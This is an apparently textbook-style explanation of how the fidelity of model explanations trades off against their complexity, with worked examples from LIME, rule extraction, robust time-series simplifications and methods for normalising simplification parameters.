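A short, loyal explanation may exist and still be very hard to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single prediction. They assume two classes and binary features. One question is which features form the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set whose values guarantee the prediction, as in an abductive explanation.

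In the table, "fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. The other entries name classes of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, and that #P is harder than Σ₂ᵖ.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest features to change to flip the class | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
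| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Count the inputs in one class when some features are fixed | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The network is at least as hard as the other two models in every row. But the shortest reason for a decision tree's prediction can also be hard to find, even though people generally consider decision trees readable. For a linear classifier the search is easy because we can rank the features by how strongly each supports the prediction and take them from the top until the class is certain.

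These results describe the worst-case time needed to find an explanation, not its length. A particular network may still have a one-feature reason for every prediction. But the results do mean that a practical algorithm may return a longer explanation than necessary, so its measured curve can lie well below the best possible curve. Barceló and colleagues also found that the fewest changes that flip the class are harder to identify in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, if the numbers in the network are short enough and certain standard complexity classes are distinct.

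Where a guarantee is too strict, we can require only that the class stays the same with a set probability, say 95%, when we fix the chosen features and draw the others at random. For the network that follows the first bit with a rare exception, fixing that bit alone keeps the class of an ordinary input with probability 0.999. A guarantee would also require fixing a second bit to rule out the exception. For parity, the weaker requirement doesn't reduce the number of bits needed, since fixing 19 of the 20 still leaves the two classes equally likely.

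Computing this probability exactly means counting inputs, the #P-complete task in the last row of the table. Estimating it is much easier, because running the network on 1,000 random completions gives the probability to within about three percentage points. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the probability for networks with a small relative error, but this matters mainly for very small probabilities. Choosing the features remains difficult, since 50 features have over two million subsets of size five.

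### Rule lists that match a network completely

Researchers have long accepted some loss of fidelity to get a smaller surrogate. TREPAN, for example, built its trees only from the network's outputs, so the trees were not guaranteed to match the network completely.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, took the opposite approach and converted the network itself into rules. Each ReLU unit's output is a linear function of the inputs within certain regions. The algorithm describes those regions with rules, starting at the first layer, and combines them layer by layer until it has rules for the predicted class. In their toy example, a network classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe by colour and size. The two resulting rules for ripeness are "red and big" and "red and medium", and any tomato that matches neither is unripe.

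Lal and Mithal trained small networks, with hidden layers of six and three units, on four public datasets, after sorting the values of each numerical feature into three ranges. The full rule lists matched 100% of the networks' predictions, as the construction guarantees. A pruned version kept only the rules that applied to at least one training example. For comparison, they also grew trees with a simplified TREPAN that used only the original training inputs. The table gives fidelity on all test inputs and on those that the network got wrong.

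| Dataset | Rules, full list | Rules, pruned list | Pruned fidelity, all / errors | Tree fidelity, all / errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% / 98.2% | 94.9% / 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% / 93.3% | 93.6% / 90.4% |
| Nursery places | 280 | 242 | 98.5% / 53.1% | 98.4% / 87.5% |
| Car evaluation | 182 | 163 | 94.5% / 53.8% | 95.1% / 38.5% |

How much fidelity an explanation loses when shortened varies widely between datasets. Dropping 96% of the rules reduced fidelity by less than one percentage point on the income data, but dropping 19 of 182 rules reduced it by 5.5 points on the car data.

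The average can also hide a loss of loyalty on the inputs the network gets wrong. On the nursery data, the pruned list still matched 98.5% of all the network's predictions, but only 53.1% of its mistakes. Someone using the list to find out why the network goes wrong would get a different class from the network's about half the time. The samples are small, since the percentages fit 32 mistakes on the nursery data and 13 on the car data, but the gap on the nursery data is too large to be due to chance. A plausible cause is that networks tend to make mistakes on unusual inputs, and pruning removed the rules that no training example had used.

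The full lists are much too long to read. The income network takes 41 yes-or-no inputs and has 277 weights and biases, but its list has 12,802 rules, or 46 for every weight or bias. The list is also longer than a table of the 1,793 distinct positive cases in the training data, though such a table would not cover new cases. A shorter list with complete fidelity may well exist, because the algorithm considers features in a fixed order, which, as Lal and Mithal acknowledge, breaks some rules into several narrower ones.

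### More flexible local surrogates

Explaining a smaller region, or replacing LIME's linear model with a more flexible one, can improve the fidelity of a local explanation. *LIMEtree* (2020), by Sokol and Flach, takes the second approach, using a single tree to explain several classes at once. If the simplified description of an input has d features that are each present or absent, there are 2^d combinations, so a tree with 2^d leaves can reproduce the classifier's output on every one. A tree needs all of those leaves to reproduce parity (whether the number of present features is odd or even), but would need fewer for most classifiers.

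Such a tree can be much larger than a linear model, even if it uses fewer features. A tree that uses six of ten features can have up to 64 leaves, while a linear model that uses all ten has ten weights and a constant.

To fit a neural decision tree, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos convert an ordinary decision tree into a small neural network, replace its yes-or-no questions with gradual ones, and train it further to match the black box near the input. The black box was a network with four hidden layers. The table gives fidelity as the average R² on the five classification datasets. GLIME, a variant of LIME, keeps the linear model but samples the nearby copies differently.

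| Dataset | LIME, linear | LIME, decision tree | LIME, neural tree | GLIME, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.640 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.420 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.590 |

With LIME's usual sampling, fidelity is lowest for the linear model, higher for the tree and highest for the neural tree on all five datasets. This appears to fit the expected trade-off between simplicity and fidelity. However, the comparison measures fidelity and consistency but doesn't count leaves or weights, so it doesn't show how much added complexity each gain in fidelity required.

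The neural tree is probably harder to read than an ordinary tree of the same shape, although Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a person can still follow a path from the root to a leaf. An ordinary question returns 1 for any value above the threshold. A gradual question returns tanh(γu), where u is the feature's distance above the threshold and γ sets the sharpness. With γ = 1, the setting in these experiments, a value 0.1 above the threshold gives only about 0.1 before the further training. Several leaves then contribute to the prediction, so the path the reader follows is only part of the calculation.

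More flexible surrogates did not always score higher. On two regression datasets, disease progression and house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear model scored 0.886 and 0.865, while the ordinary tree scored 0.562 and 0.506. The neural tree did better than the linear model on the first (0.920) and worse on the second (0.713). A tree approximates a slope with steps, so it can need many leaves to match what a linear model describes with one weight.

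Sampling made as much difference as the form of the surrogate. GLIME's linear models had higher fidelity than LIME's on all five classification datasets, and than the ordinary trees on four of them. On breast cancer, changing the sampling raised the linear model's score from 0.527 to 0.825, above even the neural tree's, so most of LIME's shortfall there came from its sampling rather than from using a linear model.

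## Choosing how simple an explanation should be

Extra leaves, weights or segments often raise loyalty, so anyone who builds an explanation has to decide when to stop adding them. There are three usual ways to turn this decision into a calculation:

- charge for size, and minimise (1 − loyalty) + λ × size;
- allow a size of at most k, and maximise loyalty;
- require a loyalty of at least t, and minimise size.

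In the penalty, λ is the gain in loyalty needed to justify each extra unit of size. With λ = 0.01, an eleventh leaf is worth adding to a tree only if it raises loyalty by more than one percentage point. A size limit makes sense when the reader has a fixed amount of attention, and a loyalty requirement makes sense when a wrong impression of the network would do harm. A penalty requires neither limit, but somebody still has to choose λ, which is harder to think about. Its value also depends on the units. If size is a fraction of a possible 100 leaves instead of a count, λ has to be 100 times as large to give the same choice.

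Vidal and Ferry write the general surrogate problem as a penalty and note that exact solvers for small trees and rule lists can handle it if the network's outputs replace the true classes. These solvers avoid the greedy mistakes that can make a larger tree less loyal than a smaller one. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* minimises a similar formula with a fidelity term, for which it suggests R² or AUC. Higher values of both are better, so minimising the formula as written would favour less loyal surrogates. The intended term is presumably something like 1 − R².

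### LIME's objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

that is, the model g for which the sum on the right is smallest. The terms are:

- G, the family of readable models that LIME may choose from, such as linear models or decision trees;
- L(f, g, π_x), the distance-weighted loss described earlier;
- Ω(g), the complexity of g, for example the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

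There is no λ, so any weight on complexity has to be part of Ω. The practical version for text sets Ω(g) to 0 if g uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more, so Ω is written as a penalty but acts as a size limit. A model with K + 1 words loses to every model with K words, however much better it fits, and using fewer than K words does not improve a model's score.

A limit of K words has a practical advantage over a penalty for each word because it does not depend on the number of changed copies. LIME's loss grows with that number, so drawing twice as many copies would halve the penalty's weight relative to the loss and tend to produce longer explanations.

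Finding the best K words exactly is impractical because a text with 50 different words has about 10 billion possible sets of ten. LIME instead uses Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. A strong enough penalty removes every word, and LIME weakens it until K words have entered. It then refits the weights of those words by least squares, without the penalty. This procedure approximates the best set of K words but can miss it.

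Ribeiro and colleagues kept the word limit K constant within their experiments, but suggested that it could depend on how much the user can handle. For an image example, they used K = 10, with patches of the image in place of words. K words may not be enough to approximate the classifier near x. If its output there depends on interactions among twenty words, LIME still returns K weights, and the user would need a separate fidelity check to detect the problem.

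### A size that no penalty selects

Penalties and limits can lead to different explanations, even if λ can be set to any value. For example, three explanations might have sizes 1, 3 and 5 and loyalties 0.70, 0.78 and 0.95, respectively. The table gives (1 − loyalty) + λ × size for each explanation at three values of λ.

| Size | Loyalty | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.0625 | λ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.3625 | 0.39 |
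| 3 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.4075 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.3625 | 0.50 |

The explanation of size 3 never has the lowest total, because no value of λ lets it beat both of the others. It beats size 1 only if 0.22 + 3λ < 0.30 + λ, so λ must be below 0.04. It beats size 5 only if 0.22 + 3λ < 0.05 + 5λ, so λ must be above 0.085. As λ rises past 0.0625, the explanation with the lowest total changes from size 5 to size 1.

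Yet the middle explanation is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves on its size or loyalty without being worse on the other. The size-1 explanation is less loyal, and the size-5 explanation is larger. A size limit of 3 or 4 units selects the middle explanation, as does a minimum loyalty of 0.75.

On a graph of loyalty against size, a straight line from the smallest explanation to the largest passes through 0.825 at size 3, and the middle explanation lies below it at 0.78. A penalty that increases by the same amount for each unit of size can select only points on the graph's upper outline, the shape of a string stretched over the points from above, so it cannot select the middle explanation.

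By varying the size limit, we can reach every trade-off that a penalty can reach, and some that it can't. If a penalty with a positive λ selects an explanation, no other explanation of that size or smaller can have higher loyalty, because it would have had a lower total and been selected instead. Setting the limit at that size therefore gives the same trade-off.

A penalty that grows faster than size can sometimes select the middle size. With λ × size³ and λ = 0.002, the totals are 0.302, 0.274 and 0.300, so size 3 has the lowest total. But choosing the right power requires knowing the shape of the trade-off beforehand. LIME's penalty, which jumps from zero to infinity, is the extreme case and works for any shape.

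The middle explanation may not be worth choosing. The first two extra units add 8 points of loyalty and the next two add 17, so someone who accepts the first two should usually accept the next two as well, unless the reader cannot manage five units at all. A size limit accounts for what the reader can manage, but ignores how much loyalty the extra units add. A limit of 4 gives up 17 points of loyalty that a limit of 5 would allow. If loyalty had been 0.949 at size 3, however, a limit of 5 would have added two units for a tenth of a point. Trying several limits is an easy way to notice both problems.

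Some methods describe a limit but enforce it as a penalty. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) scores a rule by multiplying its coverage (the share of cases to which it applies) by its confidence (how often its class is right when it applies). If confidence falls below a set threshold, the score is also multiplied by the ratio of confidence to the threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, a rule with coverage 0.25 and confidence 0.6 would score 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.1125, while a rule with coverage 0.10 and confidence 0.9 would score 0.09. The first rule would rank higher despite missing the threshold, which would surprise a user who took 0.8 for a minimum.

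### Explaining a smaller region

A local surrogate has a third adjustable quantity, the region of inputs it is meant to describe, which Poyiadzi and colleagues call coverage. A straight line can follow a short stretch of a winding class boundary but not all of it, so shrinking the region often gives better agreement from a surrogate of the same size, or the same agreement from a smaller one.

The reader learns less from an explanation that covers a smaller region. In a small enough region around almost any input, the network returns only one class, so a tree with a single leaf has a loyalty of 1 but gives the reader only the prediction they already had. Between two surrogates of equal size and equal fidelity, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one that covers the larger region.

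Shrinking the region does not always improve loyalty. The network in the earlier example returns B only between 0.50 and 0.52, on a range from 0 to 1. A tree that always predicts A has a loyalty of 0.98 over the whole range but only 0.50 between 0.49 and 0.53. The tree is wrong on the same inputs in both cases, but they make up a larger share of the smaller region.

A user can fix any two of the explanation's complexity, its agreement with the classifier and the region it covers, then optimise the third. In one example, Poyiadzi and colleagues fix the region and look for the most accurate linear model with at most k non-zero weights. We could likewise set a limit of three non-zero weights, require 95% agreement, and look for the largest region where a model can meet both conditions. That seems closest to what a reader wants to know, which is how far from this case the explanation still applies.

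Poyiadzi and colleagues usually sampled 2,000 random points inside a sphere around the explained input. On their first dataset, two interlocking crescents called half-moons, they used logistic regressions at four radii to imitate a neural network. As in the repeated draws described earlier, agreement rose and one weight changed sign as the sphere shrank, but agreement and weights barely changed between the two smallest spheres. They leave the choice between those two to the user, although they prefer coverage, which favours the larger one. A sensible general practice would be to shrink the region only until agreement and weights stop changing.

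For the circles dataset, where one class surrounds the other, the researchers used decision trees to explain a neural network. Trees with no size limit matched the network well at every radius, and they became smaller as the sphere shrank. The researchers then repeated the experiment with depth limits of 4 and 1. A tree of depth 1 makes a single cut parallel to one axis, so it can't enclose the inner class, but it can match a short piece of the circle that runs in the same direction as the cut. A depth limit of 1 therefore works only in a small sphere, and only at some positions around the circle.

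The third dataset covers diabetes patients, split into two classes at the median of a numerical outcome. Poyiadzi and colleagues used logistic regressions with a Lasso penalty as surrogates and weakened the penalty step by step at several radii. In smaller spheres, the surrogates were generally more accurate across the whole series, and those with strong penalties had fewer non-zero weights. They conclude that reducing coverage gives models that are at least as accurate and no more complex.

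Two other effects could have contributed to this result. First, a small sphere may contain mostly one class, in which case even a model with no features scores well, and overall accuracy is the only measure reported for this dataset. Second, features vary less inside a small sphere, so a model needs larger weights to produce the same change in its output. The Lasso penalizes large weights, so it will remove more features in a small sphere unless the features are rescaled for each radius. Comparing accuracy at an equal number of non-zero weights would separate the two explanations for the shorter models.

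A radius is also a poor guide to how much an explanation covers. With ten features, halving the radius leaves 1/1,024 of the volume, which may contain no real patients. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that a sphere is a generic choice and suggest stretching it to suit the user's needs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting coverage as the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit, which is easier to interpret than a radius.

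Hybrid models, as Vidal and Ferry describe them, combine a short rule list with a black box. A training procedure learns the rules together with the region where they apply, and the black box handles all other inputs. The share of inputs that the rules handle is called transparency. The rules make the actual predictions for those inputs, so their loyalty to the black box doesn't need to be measured.

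### Optimal Robust Simplifications

Telle and colleagues combine a strict requirement with penalties in Optimal Robust Simplifications, a method for explaining two-class networks that classify time series. It simplifies one series at a time. Any simplification that changes the class is out, and among the rest the method looks for the lowest value of

α × error + β × segments + γ × fragility.

Error is the sum of squared differences between the simplified and the original series. To measure fragility, the program moves each corner and both ends of the simplified series up or down by a random amount, at most 10% of the range of values in the dataset. It then redraws the lines and runs the network on the result, repeating this 10,000 times. Fragility is the share of these variants that the network puts in the other class. Telle and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean a small error, so in their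 paper it refers to a similar shape, not a matching prediction.

The weights α, β and γ are hard to set directly because the three terms have different units. Recording the same series in units a tenth as large would multiply the error by 100 but leave the number of segments unchanged. The paper describes its settings only as low, middle and high.

#### Finding the cheapest simplification

A series with 24 measurements has about 16.8 million possible simplifications, and one with 96 has about 8 × 10²⁸. If γ is 0, the method can find the best one without trying them all, by dynamic programming. Leaving aside the special treatment of the first and last lines, the calculation is

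cost(j) = min over i < j of [cost(i) + α × error(i, j) + β].

Here cost(j) is the lowest cost of simplifying the series up to point j, with j kept, and error(i, j) is the error of a straight line from point i to point j. The cost of the last line does not depend on how the earlier part was simplified, so only the best solution up to each point i matters. The program works through the points in order and stores each result. The running time grows with the cube of the series length.

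For the series 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 from the earlier example, with both ends kept, the smallest possible error is 36 with one segment, 20 with two and 0 with three. If α = 1, the penalized total is lowest with three segments when β is below 18 and with one segment when β is above 18. No value of β selects two segments, even though the program finds the true minimum for every β. Any penalty that adds a constant amount per unit can skip levels of complexity in this way.

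#### Adding robustness

The network classifies only complete series, so the fragility of part of a simplification cannot be measured, and this calculation has to leave fragility out. Telle and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. The first ranks simplifications by error and number of segments alone and keeps the q lowest-scoring ones. The second runs the network on each of these, drops those that change class, measures the fragility of the rest, and returns the one with the lowest total once fragility is included.

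The list of q simplifications might not include the best one overall. Let d be the difference between the lowest and highest first-stage costs on the list. Telle and colleagues prove that the result is optimal if γ ≤ d. Any simplification left off the list has a first-stage cost at least d above the lowest, and since fragility runs from 0 to 1, better robustness can offset at most γ of that difference.

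The proof has a gap because it assumes that the lowest-cost simplification keeps its class. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the list has three entries, with costs of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.5, so d = 0.5. If only the middle entry keeps its class and its fragility is 0.8, the method returns it with a total of 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.8. A simplification just off the list, with a cost of 1.55 and no fragility, would have been better. Nothing off the list can beat the returned simplification if its total is no higher than the first-stage cost of the last entry on the list, which is simple to check.

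The same check could save a lot of computing, because the second stage can stop as soon as the next candidate's penalty exceeds the best total so far. Telle and colleagues' running time includes the ranking but not the calls to the network. With a million candidates and 10,000 variants of each, a single series could need up to ten billion classifications.

#### What the simplifications revealed

Telle and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each of three public datasets and simplified typical examples of each class.

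The Chinatown dataset contains hourly pedestrian counts from a street corner in Melbourne, and the network separates weekends from weekdays. When the researchers raised the penalty per segment from low to medium to high, the simplified version of one example went from 11 segments to 6 to 2. Raising γ kept the six-segment version at six segments, but it changed the first segment from slightly downward to slightly upward and increased the error. This suggested that a falling start pushes the network towards the other class. Of six simplified examples, three from each class, only those from one class began with a steep fall.

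The ItalyPowerDemand dataset contains hourly electricity use, with winter and summer as the classes. A higher γ changed one example from four segments to five, which gave it two clear peaks, around hours 10 and 18. The researchers turned both observations into rules and compared them with the networks' predictions on every series in each dataset.

| Rule for one of the two classes | Agreement with the network | Network's accuracy | Rule's accuracy |
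|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown: the count falls by more than 250 from hour 0 to hour 5 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 97% |
| Chinatown: the same, with a cutoff of 325 | 99.7% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| ItalyPowerDemand: both peaks are at least 0.5 above the dip between them | 91% | 96.3% | 89.6% |

These rules are tiny surrogates that people formed by looking at simplified inputs. For Chinatown, the agreement is impressive for a single comparison of two numbers. However, the researchers raised the cutoff to 325 only after scoring the first rule, and they scored the new one on the same 363 series. They argue that their pictures of robustness would have pointed to a higher cutoff anyway. They also found both rules themselves, and nobody tried to guess a rule from the unsimplified examples under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much the simplifications helped.

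On the longer series of ECG200, the robustness term had almost no effect. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 only moved the end of one segment from time 40 to time 39. Even with q set to a million, d was only 0.00746, which is below both values of γ, so the guarantee applied to neither. Telle and colleagues estimate that over a million choices of six points give nearly the same five segments, so the list was probably full of near-copies that left the second stage with no real alternatives. They suggest discarding simplifications that differ only slightly, which seems necessary for any series of this length.

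### Setting a loyalty threshold

The experimental tool of Marti-Perez and colleagues uses the third formulation, minimising complexity subject to a loyalty requirement. The user picks a simplification algorithm and a loyalty level, say 90%, which is easier to interpret than three weights. The tool searches for the lowest value of the algorithm's detail setting, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that gives an expected loyalty of at least 90%. It then picks typical series from each class, simplifies them at that setting, and shows the results with their classes.

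The loyalty requirement applies to the average over many series. At 90%, the network assigns about one simplification in ten to a different class from the original series, and the few on the screen may include one of these. Optimal Robust Simplifications prevents this by checking every series. The tool could do something similar with little extra computation by running the network on each simplification before displaying it, and adding detail where the class has changed.

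A threshold can also return an explanation that is too simple to be useful. For Ramer–Douglas–Peucker on ECG200, Marti-Perez and colleagues list an average of six segments at 80% loyalty, one at 85%, six at 90% and 17 at 95%. The one-segment setting that reaches 85% also meets an 80% threshold, so six segments cannot be the minimum for 80%. Most likely, loyalty was already around 85% when each heartbeat was a single straight line, then fell as the explanations became more detailed, and later recovered. A user who asked for 85% would get only straight lines. Requiring a minimum kappa loyalty as well would help if the lines score well mainly because one class is more common. A user could also require every more detailed setting to meet the threshold, so that an isolated peak in loyalty doesn't determine the choice.

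### Choosing and scoring on the same sample

Marti-Perez and colleagues' experiments used the same sample of 100 series to estimate loyalty for all 100 settings. If the tool chooses from estimates like these, the measured loyalty of its choice will be at least 90% by construction, whatever its true loyalty is.

The search starts from the simplest setting and stops at the first one that reaches at least 90 matches on a sample of 100 series, so every setting that is slightly too simple has a chance to pass by luck. A setting whose true loyalty is 0.88 would pass on a random sample about one time in three. With five such settings, each tested on its own sample, at least one would pass 87% of the time. Because the settings share one sample, their errors tend to be correlated, and the real chance is between a third and 87%. When a setting passes by luck, the selected explanation is simpler than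 it should be and its reported loyalty is too high. The published numbers of segments at each loyalty level may be slightly too low for the same reason.

The same thing happens whenever someone tunes a setting and then reports the score they used to tune it. This applies to LIME's K, the radius of a local surrogate, and the cutoff of 325 in the Chinatown rule.

The simplest way to avoid an inflated loyalty score is to choose the complexity setting on one sample and measure loyalty once on another. If the score is 0.90 on the first sample and 0.88 on the second, 0.88 is the figure to report. Adjusting the setting until the second sample also reaches 0.90 would inflate the score again.

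When data are scarce, we can reverse the search, starting at full detail, where loyalty is 1 by definition, and moving towards simpler settings. At each setting, we compute the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for loyalty. We stop at the first setting where it falls below 0.90 and choose the setting before it. This procedure can choose a setting whose true loyalty is below 0.90 only if the lower end is at least 0.90 at the first such setting it reaches. The chance of that is about 2.5%, however many settings there are.

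This caution can make the explanation more detailed than necessary. With 100 series, a setting needs 96 matches to pass, so the search will often stop well before the simplest setting that is truly good enough. With 1,000 series, a setting needs 919 matches, or 91.9%.

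## Putting different methods on one complexity scale

The tool that Marti-Perez and colleagues built finds the simplest explanation at a chosen loyalty by adjusting a detail setting from 0 to 1. The four simplification algorithms they compared instead each have a parameter, α, with its own units: a distance for Ramer–Douglas–Peucker, the area of a triangle for Visvalingam–Whyatt, a sum of errors for Bottom-Up, and a penalty per segment for Optimal Simplification. A distance of 3 has no fixed relation to an area of 3, so comparing all four at α = 3 would be meaningless.

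A short series shows how the parameters differ. Its values at times 0 to 4 are 0, 2, 1, 5, 0, which form a small bump followed by a large one. At full detail it has four segments.

### The four algorithms on a short series

Ramer–Douglas–Peucker draws a line from the first point to the last and finds the point farthest from it. If that distance is at most α, the algorithm keeps only the two endpoints. Otherwise, it also keeps the farthest point and repeats the process on each side of it. Keogh, Chu and colleagues write in *An Online Algorithm for Segmenting Time Series* (2001) that researchers in cartography and image processing independently developed such "top-down" algorithms in the early 1970s.

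In the example, the first line is flat, and the point at time 3 is farthest from it, at a distance of 5. If α is 5 or more, the result is a single segment. If α is below 5, the algorithm keeps the point at time 3 and draws a line to it from the point at time 0. The point at time 2 is about 1.20 from this line, measured at right angles to it. If α is below 1.20, the algorithm keeps the point at time 2 and then checks the point at time 1, which is 1.34 from the line between times 0 and 2. Since this is more than 1.20, any α small enough to keep the point at time 2 also keeps the point at time 1. The number of segments therefore jumps from two to four, and no value of α gives three.

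This gap depends on how the program measures distance. With vertical distances, the two figures are 2.33 and 1.5 instead of 1.20 and 1.34, and any α from 1.5 up to 2.33 gives three segments.

Visvalingam–Whyatt starts with all the points. Each interior point forms a triangle with its two neighbours. The algorithm removes the point whose triangle has the smallest area, recalculates the neighbouring triangles and repeats until the smallest area exceeds α. Jason Davies' online demonstration, *Line Simplification*, describes the area as a measure of each point's importance. In the example, the triangles at times 1, 2 and 3 have areas of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Removing time 1 raises the area at time 2 to 3.5, and removing time 2 raises the area at time 3 to 10. The number of segments therefore falls by one each time α reaches 1.5, 3.5 and 10.

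The version of Bottom-Up that Marti-Perez and colleagues used starts with each point as its own piece. It then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that give the smallest error when merged. The error is the sum of the vertical gaps between the original values and a straight line from the merged piece's first point to its last. The algorithm stops when the smallest error exceeds α.

The first merges add no error, because a line through two points fits both exactly. If the program breaks ties from the left, it pairs times 0 and 1, then times 2 and 3, and leaves time 4 alone. The drawing still has all five points and four segments. Merging the two pairs gives an error of 2.67 and leaves two segments, and adding time 4 gives an error of 8 and leaves one. If the program left time 0 alone instead, it would go from four segments to three and then to one.

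Optimal Simplification uses the method of Telle and colleagues without the robustness term. It uses dynamic programming to minimize the squared error plus α times the number of segments. In the example, the smallest squared errors are 18.5 with one segment, 5.56 with two, 2.25 with three and 0 with four. A second segment therefore reduces the squared error by 12.94, a third by 3.31 and a fourth by 2.25, and the algorithm uses each of them when α is below that reduction. The best single line passes through the points at times 0 and 2 and continues to the end. The flat line that the other three algorithms draw would have an error of 30.

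| Segments | Ramer–Douglas–Peucker | Visvalingam–Whyatt | Bottom-Up | Optimal Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | α below 1.20 | below 1.5 | below 2.67 | below 2.25 |
| 3 | never | 1.5 to 3.5 | never | 2.25 to 3.31 |
| 2 | 1.20 to 5 | 3.5 to 10 | 2.67 to 8 | 3.31 to 12.94 |
| 1 | 5 or more | 10 or more | 8 or more | above 12.94 |

### The normalised complexity parameter

Marti-Perez and colleagues replace each α with a normalised complexity parameter, α_c. This parameter runs in the opposite direction to α, so 0 corresponds to a high α and few segments, and 1 to a low α and many segments. In the May 2025 version of their paper, they describe the two ends of this scale but give no formula for the values in between.

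Any formula that puts different algorithms on one complexity scale needs each algorithm's own parameter to change the number of segments in one direction only. It also needs all the algorithms to produce the same complexity at each end of the scale. Marti-Perez and colleagues state both conditions by saying that, as α increases, each algorithm goes from n − 1 segments to one without ever adding a segment.

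The first condition holds for all four. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker always splits a given stretch at the same point, so raising α can only make it stop sooner. Visvalingam–Whyatt and Bottom-Up each follow a fixed order of removals or merges, and α determines how far they go. For Optimal Simplification, suppose the best result has error E and s segments at price α, and error E′ and s′ segments at a higher price α′. Since each result is the best at its own price,

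E + αs ≤ E′ + αs′ and E′ + α′s′ ≤ E + α′s.

Adding these gives (α′ − α)(s′ − s) ≤ 0, so s′ cannot be larger than s.

Optimal Simplification can restore a point it dropped earlier, even as the number of segments falls. In the example, as the penalty on segments rises, the algorithm keeps time 2 with three segments, drops it with two, and restores it with one.

The second condition has a small exception when several points lie exactly on a straight line, as in a flat stretch. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker and Visvalingam–Whyatt then drop the middle points even at α = 0, which leaves fewer than n − 1 segments at α_c = 1. The simplified series is still identical to the original, so loyalty doesn't change.

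### Equal settings and equal complexity

The simplest formula that fits the description is

α_c = 1 − α/α_max,

where α_max is the lowest α that gives a single segment. In the example, α_max is 5, 10, 8 and 12.94 for the four algorithms in the order of the table. Setting α_c to 0.7 then gives a distance of 1.5, an area of 3, a summed error of 2.4 and a price of 3.88. The results have two, three, four and two segments.

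A comparison of loyalty at α_c = 0.7 would therefore favour Bottom-Up, which has left the series unchanged and so is certain to keep its class. The differences between the algorithms at this value come entirely from the scale. With two segments, all four keep the points at times 0, 3 and 4 and so produce the same simplified series. The two that can produce three segments also agree with each other.

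We therefore have to compare methods at the complexity they produce. Marti-Perez and colleagues do this by plotting loyalty against the average share of points kept rather than against α_c, which they use only to vary each algorithm's complexity. They describe 100 values of α_c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Including both ends would give 101, but a missing end hardly matters when the axis shows measured complexity.

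Sometimes two methods never produce explanations of the same complexity. If one produces only two or four segments and the other produces three, a study can compare each method's best result using at most three segments. It can also draw a straight line between the first method's two results. Points on that line are achievable as averages. For example, using two segments for a random half of the series and four for the rest gives an average of three. That average doesn't help a reader who can follow three segments but not four.

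### One threshold for a dataset or one for each series

The formula does not specify whether α_max is set for each series or for the whole dataset. Suppose the dataset also contains a half-height copy of the example, with the values 0, 1, 0.5, 2.5, 0. Under Visvalingam–Whyatt, the copy's number of segments changes at areas of 0.75, 1.75 and 5. With α_c at 0.7, both series get three segments if each has its own α_max. If both use the larger α_max of 10, the threshold is 3 for both, and the taller series gets three segments but the shorter one gets two.

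A shared threshold removes bumps below the same absolute size in every series, while separate thresholds remove bumps that are small relative to their own series. This choice can change the average complexity and loyalty, and so move the curve, even when measured complexity is on the horizontal axis. A study should state which version it used.

Dividing by a series' own α_max also removes the units for three of the algorithms. Halving every value halves all the areas and summed errors and quarters all the squared errors, so the ratio α/α_max at each change stays the same. The perpendicular distances in Ramer–Douglas–Peucker do not shrink in proportion, because the time axis has not changed. For the half-height series, the two critical distances are 0.90 at time 2 and 0.73 at time 1, so three segments are now possible. Setting α_c to 0.7 gives a threshold of 0.75 and produces three segments,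 although the same setting gave two for the full-height series. Changing the units from volts to half-volts would therefore change the drawing, when it should have no effect. Using vertical distances instead of perpendicular ones avoids the problem.

### Other ways to normalise

A logarithmic scale is an alternative to the linear one:

α_c = ln(α_max/α) / ln(α_max/α_min).

The logarithmic scale needs a smallest positive threshold, α_min, because zero has no logarithm. Equal steps in α_c then multiply α by a constant factor. Keogh and colleagues spaced their thresholds similarly when they compared three families of algorithms. For each dataset, they picked a threshold that looked reasonable and tested six values around it, each twice the one before. They gave all three families the same error threshold and compared the resulting errors. This comparison favours an algorithm that stops with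 more lines.

The logarithmic scale helps when most of the detail is small. Suppose a series has one peak 5 units high and dozens of wiggles between 0.01 and 0.04 units high. On a linear scale, each 0.01 step in α_c changes the distance threshold for Ramer–Douglas–Peucker by 0.05, so all the wiggles are missing at α_c = 0.99 and all are back at α_c = 1. On a logarithmic scale from 0.005 to 5, about 20 settings fall between 0.01 and 0.04, so the wiggles return gradually.

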